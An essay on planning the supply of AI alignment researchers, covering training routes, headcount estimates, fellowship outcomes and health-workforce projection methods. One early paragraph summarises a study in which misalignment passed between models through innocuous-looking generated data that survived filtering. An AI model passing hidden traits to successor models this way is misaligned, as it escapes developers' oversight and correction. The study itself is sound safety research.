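# Planning the supply of alignment researchers when training takes years

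## Who does alignment research and how long training takes

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and checking that they do. Most alignment researchers needed years of preparation, so the funders and AI companies that pay for training must decide how many people to train well before they know how many they will want. A student who started a doctorate in computer science this autumn will, at the usual pace, finish in 2032. By some forecasts, AI could do the student's job before then. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the training programme MATS, cited an average forecast of about 2030 for human-level AI in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

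The *training lag* is the time between the decision to train someone and that person's first independent work. A person's *AI timelines* are the probabilities they assign to AI reaching a given level of capability by various dates. A funder with short timelines who pays for long training may get researchers after the period when they mattered most. But if the funder holds back for that reason and AI advances more slowly than expected, there will be nobody to hire in 2032, and training more researchers will take another six years.

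### The work and the employers

In one representative project, fellows at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a language model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers. They trained a second model on the numbers, and it developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. This happened even after strict filtering of the data. Misalignment (a tendency to do things the developers don't want) spread the same way, and the effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model. Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, so a bad trait could pass to a new model without anyone spotting it in the data.

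The owl project needed someone to think of that question and someone to build the datasets, run the training and rule out more mundane explanations. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours separates these two jobs in *AI safety technical research*. Research leads propose projects, set direction and manage a team, while contributors carry out the research, though the distinction has become less clear at some large companies. The owl project was empirical, meaning that the fellows experimented on existing models. Theoretical work, which is mostly proofs and mathematical frameworks about systems that do not exist yet, offers fewer jobs.

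Alignment researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI; nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR; university groups at places like Berkeley and Cambridge; and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The field was tiny until recently, with around 300 people in 2022 by 80,000 Hours' estimate.

These employers look for different things in a researcher. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior people in the field on condition of anonymity. Company teams require very strong software skills because new hires work in an enormous shared codebase. Small nonprofits mostly exist to pursue their founder's idea, and want people who can run experiments quickly. Academics care more about ties to the older literature on AI. A researcher who is fully trained for a university group can therefore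 need another year to meet a company's requirements, so no single figure for the training lag is accurate for all employers.

### Routes in

The doctorate is the slowest route and the best documented. *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, from the US government statistics agency NCSES, covers the 2,595 people who earned US research doctorates in computing in 2024. Their median time was 5.7 years in the doctoral programme and 7.0 years since entering graduate school, and their median age was 30.8. The figures come from a yearly census of graduates rather than a sample survey, so they are about as reliable as any on the subject. However, they leave out everyone who quit, and they describe computing as a whole, of which alignment is a small part.

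Two things push the date later than 2032. A funder who pays for a place today will normally see the student start next autumn, which moves the date to 2033. 80,000 Hours also warns that applicants may first need a year or two as a research assistant to collect the publications and references that admissions committees look for. But doctoral students do research while they train, so their contribution can begin before they graduate. 80,000 Hours argues that with a good supervisor this work can be as useful as anything else a person might do early in a career, and that a student who learns that time is short can drop out. That seems right, so the graduation date is a late estimate of when independent work begins, though nobody knows by how much.

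The other training routes are shorter, at least on paper. A fellowship is a paid programme, usually three to six months long, in which newcomers do research under an experienced researcher, called a mentor. MATS and Anthropic run two of the best known. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a personal website but a recent and detailed one, lists many more. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and MATS also advertised salaried residencies for people who are already senior in some field.

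| Programme | Length | Meant for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA (a bootcamp) | 4–5 weeks | Engineers who need the technical groundwork | Larkin |
| ERA fellowship | 10 weeks | People at any career stage | Larkin |
| MATS fellowship | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6–12 months | Newcomers and early-career researchers | MATS, MATS |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Small teams taking one project to publication | Larkin |
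| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Engineers and scientists; no doctorate needed | Anthropic |
| Astra fellowship | 5 months | People moving into full-time safety work | Larkin |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | Professors, founders, senior engineers | Anthropic |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | Experienced researchers with their own agenda | MATS |

The lengths in the table are accurate but slightly misleading, because they leave out the wait before a programme starts and any extension after it. Applications for the next cohort of the MATS fellowship closed on 6 September 2026, and the cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027. MATS gives more than 80% of fellows an extension, which starts about two weeks after the main programme. Someone who applied at the deadline and gets an extension will finish between late October 2027 and April 2028, roughly fourteen to twenty months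 after applying. That is still less than a third of the time a doctorate takes.

The bigger reason for caution is that twelve weeks covers only the last part of training for people who did the rest elsewhere, usually at someone else's expense. In most cases, as yams and colleagues concede, the skills for a meaningful contribution take years to build, and a ten-week research phase can't supply them. MATS finds it more reliable to admit people who are 90% of the way there. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median fellow is 27 and that about 15% already hold doctorates, though another 20% are still undergraduates or never took a degree. Larkin repeats an estimate from May 2026 that the selective full-time programmes accept between 3% and 10% of applicants, and Anthropic's fellowship closer to 1.6%.

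We know much less about what fellows do afterwards than about how long they stay. Richards reported a 2024 survey of alumni from the first four MATS programmes in which 78% said they were working on alignment. Only 72 people answered, 46% of those eligible. If none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, the true share would be about 36%. That is surely too low, but the survey alone can't rule it out. MATS has since reported that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, which is consistent with the survey but also comes from the organisation that trained them. In Richards's survey, 29% of respondents described themselves as doing alignment research "independently", which may only mean that they had no employer. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a newer dataset of more than 600 alumni from several fellowships, which should eventually help, but it lists how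 many are still in the field after one, two or three years as an open question.

The remaining route is to apply for a job without going through a programme, as a software engineer or physicist might. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people from other quantitative fields make the move in under a year, and thinks strong software engineers can apply for contributor jobs immediately; for others, the move may take several years. Google DeepMind's safety team once gave research engineers a rough test, which was whether they could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours, or a couple of months of full-time work. People told yams and colleagues that good experimentalists from outside the field can still need six months or more to catch up.

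*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarises a survey in which several leaders of safety organisations thought that one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course or fellowship could be enough. Their estimate excluded technical research jobs, so it doesn't apply here. Recruitment also takes time. One senior professional interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. Most of the people in that study wanted non-research roles, and hiring for research may well be faster. Still, the training lag should include the months between being ready to work and starting a job, which course lengths leave out.

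### From a first job to independent work

A first job in alignment research can come quickly. More than 35% of past Anthropic fellows went on to work full-time at the company after a four-month programme, and over 65% published work from their fellowship. Fellows do real research, but they choose and shape projects that their mentors propose. The training lag is the time it takes to reach a later point, when a researcher can work out alone what to study.

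The two kinds of skill take different amounts of time to learn because feedback comes sooner for one than for the other. Someone who codes an experiment finds out within minutes or hours whether the code works, and can get hundreds of such lessons in a month. Someone who chooses a research question may wait months to learn whether it was a good one, and even then can't be sure whether the idea or the execution was at fault. Researchers call the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing *research taste*. In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) at Google DeepMind, expects research taste to take a while to learn because the feedback is slow and hard to interpret. Nanda's main remedy is to learn from a mentor's experience by guessing what the mentor will say about a decision, hearing the answer,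 and working out why the two differ. This works only for newcomers who have a mentor, and mentors are scarce.

People also differ in which of these skills they rely on. yams and colleagues sort researchers into "iterators", who make progress by running many experiments, and "connectors", who link theory to experiment and open up new lines of work. An iterator with proven technical ability, a problem and people to work with can become useful fairly soon. Connectors develop over a long period of reading and arguing with other specialists, and produce little during that time. A third group, "amplifiers", manage people and projects, and learn most of that in ordinary jobs outside the field. These are impressions from interviews, not measurements of training time, but they fit what one would expect from the feedback each group gets.

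The training lag depends a good deal on whether research taste carries over from other sciences, and informed people disagree about whether it does. Anthropic built its residency on the view that senior people in quantitative fields often already know how to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing, and mainly lack an understanding of current AI. If so, a professor of physics might be working independently within six months. Nanda's *My Research Process* says instead that taste often translates badly from other fields. Anthropic was writing to recruit people, and the residency has no results yet because applications for the round closed only on 22 November 2026. Nanda has supervised many newcomers, but most of them were presumably younger than the people the residency is after. Both views could be right if newcomers bring the habit of asking whether a question is worth a year's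 work, but not the sense of which AI questions are. Planners would do well to assume more than six months until the first residents have a record.

Researchers start supervising others later still, and the evidence on this stage is thinnest. The vast majority of research leads have doctorates, according to 80,000 Hours, which would put most of them past 30 before they begin supervising. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, mentioned Nanda and Chris Olah of Anthropic as well-known exceptions who broke in very young. Kidd replied that they were prodigies, which is a good reason not to plan around them. Kidd also described employers who have money and vacancies but want recruits who will soon be able to lead projects and manage people. These employers are short of the people who take longest to train, and a programme that gets people into their first job in four months has only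 started that training.

### Physicians, and the vocabulary of planning

Medicine has faced this problem for much longer. According to *Why Health Workforce Projections Are Worth Doing*, a paper from the Association of American Medical Colleges, a physician in the United States spends four years in college, three or four in medical school and three to seven in residency or fellowship. That is ten to fifteen years in total. If existing schools are full, a new one takes another five to ten years to plan and build.

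The academic route into alignment is about as long, counted the same way from the start of college. The median computing doctorate in NCSES's figures came 8.3 years after the bachelor's degree, so a typical graduate left school about twelve years earlier. The law prevents anyone from practising surgery after a twelve-week course, but alignment requires no licence, so a funder can find a mathematician or an engineer who has already completed ten of those years and pay for the last one. This makes the lag much shorter but also much less predictable, because it depends on whom the funder can find. The lag stays short only while other fields keep producing people who are nearly ready and willing to move.

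Health planners also distinguish predictions from projections, and the distinction applies well to alignment research. A *prediction* is a claim about what will happen, while a *projection* describes what would follow from stated assumptions, such as training places staying at today's number and people retiring at today's rates. AAMC doubts that anyone can accurately predict a health workforce, because too much depends on politics, technology and millions of private decisions. Projections can still be useful when events turn out differently, and sometimes they cause the difference. For example, students may avoid a specialty after reading that it will have a surplus.

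Most projections rest on *stocks* and *flows*. The stock is the number of people working now; the flows are those who enter and those who leave each year. The sum is simple:

stock next year = stock this year + entrants − leavers

The planner repeats the calculation for each year up to the target date. In medicine, the entrants are new graduates, people returning to work and arrivals from abroad, and the leavers are those who retire, stop practising or die. If training takes six years, the people who enter in 2030 after training started in 2024, and no decision made now can change their number. Anyone who wants more alignment researchers by 2030 than are already in doctoral programmes will have to recruit people who trained for something else.

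## Counting researchers and projecting supply

Health planners usually break the entrants and leavers in that sum into quantities they can measure:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − attrition) + trainees who finish × share of them who take a post

*Attrition* is the share of the stock that leaves the field in a year. Suppose 1,000 people practise a specialty. Over a year, 5% of them leave, 80 trainees finish and 90% of those trainees take a post. Next year's stock is 1,000 × 0.95 + 80 × 0.9 = 1,022.

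Medicine has reasonable data for each term. Physicians need a licence, so planners can count the current stock from licensing registers after removing people who no longer practise. They can estimate attrition from physicians' ages and surveys of retirement plans. Hospitals know how many residents they have in each year of training, so planners can also estimate how many will graduate over the next few years. Nearly all of those graduates take a post, because hardly anyone spends a decade qualifying as a surgeon and then changes career. Physician projections have still sometimes been badly wrong.

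Alignment has no register. The usual figure for the stock comes from one person's spreadsheet, and the other three terms are rougher still.

### Counting organisations

Stephen McAleese, who made the spreadsheet, estimated that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or part-time work that adds up to it. McAleese repeated the estimate for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) and got 604 FTEs at 67 active technical organisations, plus about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. An exponential curve fitted to the technical figures from 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year.

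McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then intuitively guessed its FTE count. These guesses can be far off for any one organisation. A reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another. The corrected list has it once, with 30.

The figures for AI companies look low. The list gives Anthropic 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, a total of 90, or 15% of the field. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures surprised one reader, and another put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese had counted only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability, and agreed that including employees who do some safety work as part of their jobs could raise the total considerably. The list also overcounts in places. It includes 48 technical FTEs at MATS and two organisations that run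 shared offices, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, although many of their staff presumably organise programmes and don't do research.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which has run AI safety courses since 2021, now have full-time roles in the field. McAleese counted 1,100 FTEs across technical and non-technical work, so BlueDot's alumni would make up about nine in ten of them. That is hard to believe, because the field's older organisations predate BlueDot. Either McAleese missed many people or BlueDot defines AI safety roles broadly, and quite possibly both.

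### How fast the field has grown

The 21% growth rate is less reliable than the count, because the list has staff numbers only for 2025. To draw a curve back to 2010, McAleese assumed that every organisation has had its present staff since the year it was founded. The curve therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010 and 40 at Anthropic in 2021. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the field, against about 50 on the curve, and McAleese agreed that the curve was too high there. Because the curve rises only when new organisations are founded, it leaves out hiring at existing ones, such as Anthropic's since 2021, and makes growth look slower than it was.

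McAleese's 2022 model instead assumed that an organisation starts with one FTE and adds staff steadily until it reaches its current size. Anthropic would then have 1 FTE in 2021, about 11 in 2022 and 40 in 2025. The choice between the two assumptions matters a lot. The table applies each one to the 2025 list and compares the results with McAleese's 2022 count. The last column projects forward from 604 at each growth rate.

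| Basis for the 2022 figure | FTEs in 2022 | Annual growth, 2022–2025 | FTEs in 2030 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 list, same staff since founding | 386 | 16% | about 1,270 |
| McAleese's count in 2022 | 300 | 26% | about 1,920 |
| 2025 list, steady growth from one FTE | about 160 | 56% | about 5,600 |

The bottom row must be too low for 2022, since McAleese found 300 FTEs at the time with a shorter list of organisations. The top row is almost certainly too high. The remaining rate, about 26%, is also doubtful because some of the rise from 300 to 604 came from adding organisations that already existed in 2022. Kidd gives a similar rate in *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 essay that says the number of working researchers grows 25% a year and applications to MATS grow 80%. But Kidd doesn't explain how to derive the 25%, and McAleese thanks Kidd for sharing data on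 organisations, so the two rates may not be independent.

These rates are extrapolated from a trend, not derived from the stock-and-flow equation. They include no term for trainees or for people who leave, so a funder can't use them to work out how another hundred training places would affect supply.

One critic argued from past revisions that the 2025 count is far too low. In 2022 McAleese estimated that the field had fewer than 50 researchers in 2016, but by 2025 the estimate for 2016 had risen above 100. The critic reasoned that each recount adds people who had already been working in the field for years, so the latest count must be missing such people too. Based on the size of past revisions, the critic estimated that the true number is 50–100% higher than the count, or roughly 900 to 1,200 researchers.

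Most of the evidence for this disappears when the two assumptions about staff numbers are separated. The 2025 list gives 108 FTEs for 2016 if staff numbers never change, but about 35 if organisations grow steadily from one FTE. McAleese switched from assuming steady growth to assuming constant staff numbers, which is enough to explain the whole revision even if no researchers had been missed. The revisions are therefore not a good reason to think the count is too low, though the company figures and BlueDot's alumni suggest the field may be 50% larger than the count.

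### Testing the 2022 projection

McAleese's 2022 model also projected 484 technical FTEs for 2025. The count was 604, so the projection was 20% too low. That would be a respectable result for a small field over a three-year period that included the release of ChatGPT and the creation of several government institutes.

The test is flawed, though, because the 2025 list is longer and includes some organisations that were already running in 2022, so an unknown part of the 120 extra FTEs already existed then. The same person also made both estimates using similar guesswork, so any tendency to miss company staff would affect both. If the true stock in 2025 was 900, the projection was 46% too low. A better test would recount the organisations on the 2022 list and add only those founded since. It would still cover only three years, about half the length of a doctorate.

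### Counting papers and authors

Counting conference papers provides a check that doesn't depend on anyone's list of organisations. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that AI safety papers at leading conferences rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the increase came after 2023, with the count rising from 160 that year to 580 in 2024. On average the number doubled every year, far faster than any of the headcounts above grew.

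Some of this is growth in AI research generally, since the percentages imply that accepted papers of every kind roughly tripled. Much of the rest probably comes from existing AI researchers who took up safety topics when chatbots became important. An academic who writes one paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) adds to the paper count but adds little to the number of FTEs.

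Counting authors comes closer to what a planner wants. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) starts from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It selects the relevant ones with keywords and a language model, then sorts authors by whether their papers used terms from AI safety, from AI ethics (which studies harms such as bias) or from both. It found 9,634 authors who had written only on safety, but 87% of them had a single paper in six years, which leaves 1,233 with two or more.

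That is about twice McAleese's count, but the two numbers measure different things, so the gap doesn't confirm the critic's estimate. Roytburg and Miller's 1,233 includes anyone who published twice in six years, including students who have since left and many people who spend most of their time on something else. On the other hand, they put any author whose safety papers matched even one ethics keyword into a separate mixed group, which has another 2,328 people with at least two papers. They also left out preprints and blog posts, and in MATS's 2024 alumni survey the most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong.

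Still, the papers show that much safety research happens outside the organisations McAleese listed. Roytburg and Miller found about three distinct authors for every paper. At that rate, the 1,282 papers from 2025 would have nearly 4,000 author credits, and the 604 FTEs would have needed more than six each to account for them all.

People disagree about who counts as an alignment researcher, and better data wouldn't settle that. *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. As exceptions, it named the Alignment Research Center, another organisation that had launched the day before, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. A commenter objected that people who study how to supervise, understand and correct present models also work on alignment, and guessed that "a few hundred people" were doing so directly. That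 guess is the closest thing to a 2026 headcount. Applying McAleese's 21% to the 2025 count gives about 730, on the broader definition that includes evaluations and AI security.

A planner could defend an estimate of anywhere from a few dozen to well over a thousand current alignment researchers, depending on the definition. The broad definition is more useful for most training decisions, because someone who learns to evaluate models can usually move to other technical safety work. But the planner has to count current researchers and trainees by the same definition, and published figures rarely make that possible.

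### What becomes of fellows

The equation has separate terms for people who never take a post and people who take one and later leave, but MATS's figure of about 80% doesn't distinguish between them. Kidd gave the figure in a fundraising appeal for the 2026 programmes, and it covers alumni who finished before 2025. Someone who finished in 2022 counts towards the 80% only if they entered AI safety and were still there about three years later. If the average alum had finished two years earlier, the figure could mean either that everyone entered the field and about 11% then left each year, or that 80% entered and nobody left. The difference matters to a funder because the first case calls for better jobs and the second for better training or selection.

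The 80% also includes all kinds of AI safety work, including policy. The 2024 survey allows a narrower estimate for technical posts. Excluding independent researchers lowers the share doing alignment research from 78% to 49%. In a separate question, 54% said they had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round, and 64% of those who then gave details had accepted an offer. If the people who gave details were typical, about 35% of respondents took a new job. Some respondents would be hard to classify in any count, such as a postdoc on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in spare time, and others who had gone back to a doctorate.

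MATS (2026) reports a newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, which 123 of roughly 450 alumni answered. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound. The breakdown by cohort puts the share of respondents at an AI safety organisation between 83% and 100%, while the written summary puts it at 50% to 80% or more. These ranges are hard to reconcile, and neither is safe to use in a projection.

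*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes Christopher Clay's broader dataset, which covers 647 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and the governance programme GovAI. Clay's first pass also put the share working in AI safety at around 80%. But Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety, used AI tools to extract the data and judged the cases by eye. He regards the result as only a rough guide. At least one reader was very surprised that the share was so high.

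The dataset is better on repeat fellowships, which take less judgement to identify. Clay found that 139 of the 647 people, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Of these, 80 had done one before the fellowship that put them in the dataset and 72 had done one after it, with some in both groups. The second number will grow, because some of the 647 hadn't finished yet. Repeating may be sensible for someone who needs six months to change careers and can only get three at a time, but for supply projections it means that the number of fellowship places overstates the number of new people.

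### A consistency check

The last term is the number of trainees. Kairos and Constellation, which both run training programmes, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 non-research fellows will train in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. If 30% of the research fellows took technical posts, a little below the 35% from MATS's survey, 600 people would join a field of about 600 and double it in a year. But at 21% growth, the field would add only 126 net new posts. If 10% of current researchers also left, employers would need another 60 people to replace them, for a total of 186 hires, less than a third of the 600 new entrants.

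MATS has moved to three fellowships a year, each with about 120 fellows (MATS, 2026). If 35% of those 360 fellows take a job, MATS alone would supply 126 people, which happens to be all the growth the fitted rate allows. The other 1,640 fellows would have to compete for the 60 replacement posts with new doctoral graduates and engineers who apply directly.

Repeat fellowships explain little of this. If about 12% of places go to people who have already done a fellowship, as in Clay's data, 2,000 places still train about 1,750 new people. The overlap may be larger, since Clay looked only at programmes that could lead straight to a job, but it would have to be much larger to matter. Part-time programmes probably explain more. The 2,000 is a headcount, and a student who spends ten hours a week on a project will often go back to a degree afterwards. Even if half of all fellows were part-time and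 none of that half took a post, 30% of the rest would be 300 people, still well above 186.

Timing explains some of the gap. Most MATS fellows get an extension, so many of those who finish a 2026 cohort will look for work in 2027. The people who took posts this year mostly trained in 2025, when MATS ran two cohorts of about 100 fellows each. Dividing this year's posts by this year's fellows therefore makes the programmes look less successful than they are. The delay also means that the number of applicants will rise.

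The remaining explanations are that the field is bigger than the count, that it is growing faster than 21%, or that most fellows don't take technical posts. For each combination of field size and growth rate, the table shows the share of 1,750 fellows who would take a technical post if 10% of researchers leave each year and fellows fill every opening.

| True stock in 2025 | Growth of 21% | Growth of 40% |
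|---|---|---|
| 600 FTEs | 11% | 17% |
| 900 FTEs | 16% | 26% |
| 1,200 FTEs | 21% | 34% |

Reaching 30% requires a stock nearly twice McAleese's count and growth nearly twice the fitted rate, neither of which is absurd. But fellows don't fill every opening, so the real shares must be lower than those in the table. Most likely, McAleese's count is too low, growth has picked up, and perhaps one fellow in five takes a technical post within a year or so. This is compatible with MATS's 80%, because MATS is unusually selective and its figure includes policy staff, founders and people working independently.

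A funder who applied the 80% rate to all 2,000 places would expect 1,600 new researchers a year, and might reasonably decide that the field has enough training places. If the rate is one in five, the same places produce 400. The quickest way to find out which is closer would be to ask everyone who finished a fellowship in 2025, including the less selective fellowships, who employs them now.

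## Need, demand and shortage

Suppose the survey found that fellowships supply 400 new alignment researchers a year. Whether that is too few depends on whether it is compared with need or demand. *Need* is the number of workers it would take to reach a chosen standard, whether or not anyone will pay for them. *Demand* is the number that employers will hire at a given salary. *Physician supply forecast* (Roberfroid, Leonard and Stordeur, 2009) applies the same distinction to medicine, where need is the care that would keep people healthy and demand is the care they will seek and can afford.

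A field can have fewer researchers than the work requires and still have more than employers can pay for. Suppose the work requires 3,000 researchers, employers have money for 1,000, and 1,300 qualified people want those jobs. The field is 1,700 researchers short of need, yet 300 qualified people can't find work in it.

Economists usually reserve the word *shortage* for unmet demand. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines it as a lasting gap in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the going pay and conditions. It borrows a separate term, "social demand shortage", for cases where the market produces fewer workers than society would like.

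The difference between need and demand matters because only unmet demand tends to correct itself. Employers who can't fill their posts raise salaries, students notice, and more of them train, as Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003) explain in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* But if a country needs more scientists and nobody offers them jobs, the need gives students no reason to train.

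### Four ways to estimate a requirement

Roberfroid and colleagues found four main methods in physician planning.

| Method | Calculation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio | Today's workers per head × future population | Today's number of workers is about right |
| Use of services | Services each age group uses now × future size of the group ÷ services per worker | People now get the right care from the right workers |
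| Need | Cases that call for treatment ÷ cases one worker can treat | Experts know what each case calls for, and every need can and should be met |
| Benchmark | Staffing in a leaner health system, scaled up to the whole population | The leaner system treats similar people, and they do no worse |

The constant ratio is the simplest method and the most common in Europe, according to *Methods and Tools Used to Estimate the Shortages of Medical Staff*. It can't detect an existing shortage, because it assumes there isn't one. Australia had 20% too few radiation oncologists in 1997 by a needs-based estimate, and a constant ratio would have kept that gap indefinitely. Projecting the use of services has a similar weakness, since it counts unnecessary visits as need and leaves out people who never got to see a doctor.

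The need method works best for a single specialty whose cases can be counted. Australian planners expected one radiation oncologist to treat 250 new patients a year. If 50,000 patients a year should have radiotherapy, the country needs 200 radiation oncologists. An American advisory committee, GMENAC, tried something similar for every specialty in the early 1980s.

American planners often took their benchmarks from health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which provide care for a fixed fee and so have a reason not to employ more specialists than they need. Even so, one HMO's staffing implied that the United States should have 12.2% more endocrinologists than it had.

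Who makes the estimate also matters. Specialists wrote most of the published forecasts for their own specialties. The example that most struck Roberfroid and colleagues was a study projecting that the number of general paediatricians would grow much faster than the number of children. At a constant ratio of paediatricians to children, that would mean a surplus. The study concluded that paediatricians might need to offer more services, take on young adults or compete for children whom other doctors now treat.

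### When the method decides the answer

*A comparison of three methods for estimating the requirements for medical specialists* (1997) covers American ear, nose and throat specialists. The researchers based need on a panel of the specialists themselves, demand on a government model, and a benchmark on three large HMOs. Roberfroid and colleagues give the results for 1994, when 7,006 of these specialists were in practice. Estimated need was 6,611, which meant a surplus of 395, while estimated demand was 8,860, which meant a shortage of 1,854. A planner using the panel's estimate might have cut training slightly, but one using the government model would have wanted about a quarter more specialists.

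Need probably came out lower than demand because a panel can exclude visits that do no good or that a family doctor could handle, while a model based on use counts them all. The panel's members had an interest in a high number, so self-interest is unlikely to explain the low figure.

Even within each model, the researchers could turn a shortage into a surplus by changing one or more key assumptions. In 1995 the managed-care industry thought the country should have between 1.8 and 3 of these specialists per 100,000 people, according to ENTtoday. For a population of about 263 million, that is 4,700 to 7,900 specialists, so the 7,006 in practice could have been far too many or somewhat too few.

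Sometimes every method shows a shortage, even though the estimates of its size differ. Four estimates of how many eye doctors Ontario would require in 2005 ranged from 489 to 585 full-time equivalents, and 387 people were practising. The shortfall was about 100 to 200, and a planner could have started training more eye doctors without deciding which estimate was best.

### Pay, vacancies and dynamic shortages

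Economists often look at how employers behave instead of estimating requirements. Barnow and colleagues consider a rise in the number and duration of vacancies the best sign of a shortage. In a shortage, pay should also rise faster than in jobs that require similar training. Hira (2022), in *Is There Really a STEM Workforce Shortage?*, calls this the most direct measure. Neither sign is conclusive. Even a healthy labour market has some vacancies, and pay may stay flat during a shortage if a government or insurer sets it.

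Barnow and colleagues looked for shortages in four occupations where the press or earlier research had reported them, and found none, probably because of the recession. Pharmacists had been scarce a few years earlier, when grocery stores were adding pharmacies and existing pharmacies were extending their hours. Pay rose, posts became harder to fill, and employers eventually wanted fewer pharmacists. A shortage can therefore end because employers drop some of their plans, even if training does not increase.

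If pay rises whenever workers are scarce, it isn't obvious why any shortage should last. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, proposed an answer for engineers and scientists, which was that demand keeps growing while salaries take time to catch up. They called this a *dynamic shortage*. Arrow (1958) worked out the mathematics in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, and the version for a single occupation is short. Let X be the number of posts that employers can't fill at current pay, and suppose they raise pay in proportion to it:

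rise in pay per year = k × X

A higher *k* means that employers react faster. Each extra $1,000 of pay attracts *a* more workers and leads employers to drop *b* posts. Meanwhile, demand grows by *e* posts a year:

change in X per year = e − k(a + b)X

The shortage grows until the two terms on the right are equal, and then settles at:

X = e ÷ k(a + b)

Suppose demand for some kind of researcher grows by 100 posts a year, and each extra $1,000 in salary attracts three people and eliminates two posts. Employers raise salaries by $100 a year for every unfilled post, so *k* is 0.1 when pay is measured in thousands of dollars. The shortage settles at 100 ÷ (0.1 × 5) = 200 posts, with pay rising by $20,000 a year. If employers react twice as fast, the shortage falls to 100 posts, but pay still ends up rising by $20,000 a year.

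Slow training makes the shortage worse. If nobody can qualify in time to respond to higher pay, *a* is zero, the shortage settles at 500 posts and pay rises by $50,000 a year. In every version of the model, vacancies persist and pay keeps rising. If employers complain of a shortage for years while pay hardly moves, they probably can't or won't pay the market salary, and a model of slow adjustment doesn't describe their problem.

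### Applying the methods to alignment

A constant ratio has to be set relative to some population, and the obvious one for alignment is AI research as a whole. If the number of papers at leading AI conferences triples by 2030, as it roughly did in the five years to 2025, and alignment keeps pace, McAleese's 604 FTEs will become about 1,800. But safety's share of those papers also grew over those five years. A planner who had held the 2020 share constant would have planned for about a thirteenth of the safety papers that appeared in 2025, and there is no particular reason to think that either year's share was right. A constant ratio would also preserve today's mix of work, including theory's small share. Most of the researchers in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* work on empirical topics such as jailbreaks and robustness.

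For alignment research, the equivalent of projecting the use of services is projecting how many posts employers will fund. These posts depend on a few employers and even fewer funders, whereas hospital use reflects the separate decisions of millions of patients. The technical organisations on McAleese's list average nine FTEs, and one funder, Coefficient Giving, probably supplies more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. If that funder changed its priorities, a trend fitted to past hiring would be useless.

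Need is the hardest to estimate because nobody knows how much research is enough. The radiotherapy calculation uses the number of patients and the number one specialist can treat. Alignment has no agreed list of problems to solve and no reliable figure for how long each would take. Two people could correctly calculate needs of 500 and 50,000 researchers because they started from different assumptions about how difficult alignment is. Need is easier to estimate for checking AI systems than for working out how to align them, although someone still has to decide how many months of testing are enough. If a government required eight people to test each new model for three months, and companies released 30 such models a year, the testing would take 60 FTEs.

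A planner might use the AI company with the most alignment staff as a benchmark. On McAleese's figures, which look low, Anthropic has 40 FTEs, and bringing Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta up to 40 each would raise the four companies' total from 90 to 160. A fairer comparison would allow for the size of each company. But health planners accept a health system with fewer staff as a benchmark only when its patients do no worse, and alignment has no comparable measure of results, so nobody can say how much safer a company's models become when it employs 40 alignment researchers instead of 15.

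Pay and vacancies are a better place to start, because employers already have much of the data. Hira suggests using companies' own records of how many days posts stay open, how many candidates accept offers and how large signing bonuses are. The right comparison for alignment researchers' pay is the pay of other AI researchers with similar experience, since salaries across the industry can rise for reasons unrelated to alignment.

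The public evidence on vacancies is thin. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* takes vacancies directly from the hiring systems of AI safety organisations. Only 11 of its 69 roles state a minimum number of years' experience. The median minimum among those 11 is four years, and hardly any require two or less. A single snapshot can't show how long posts stay open, but repeating it every month would.

Barnow and colleagues expect employers who are short of workers to recruit from further afield, lower their requirements or train people themselves. The residencies at Anthropic and MATS are a way to recruit senior people from further afield, but there is little sign that employers are lowering their requirements for beginners. This pattern is what one would expect if senior researchers were scarce and junior ones plentiful.

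### What employers say

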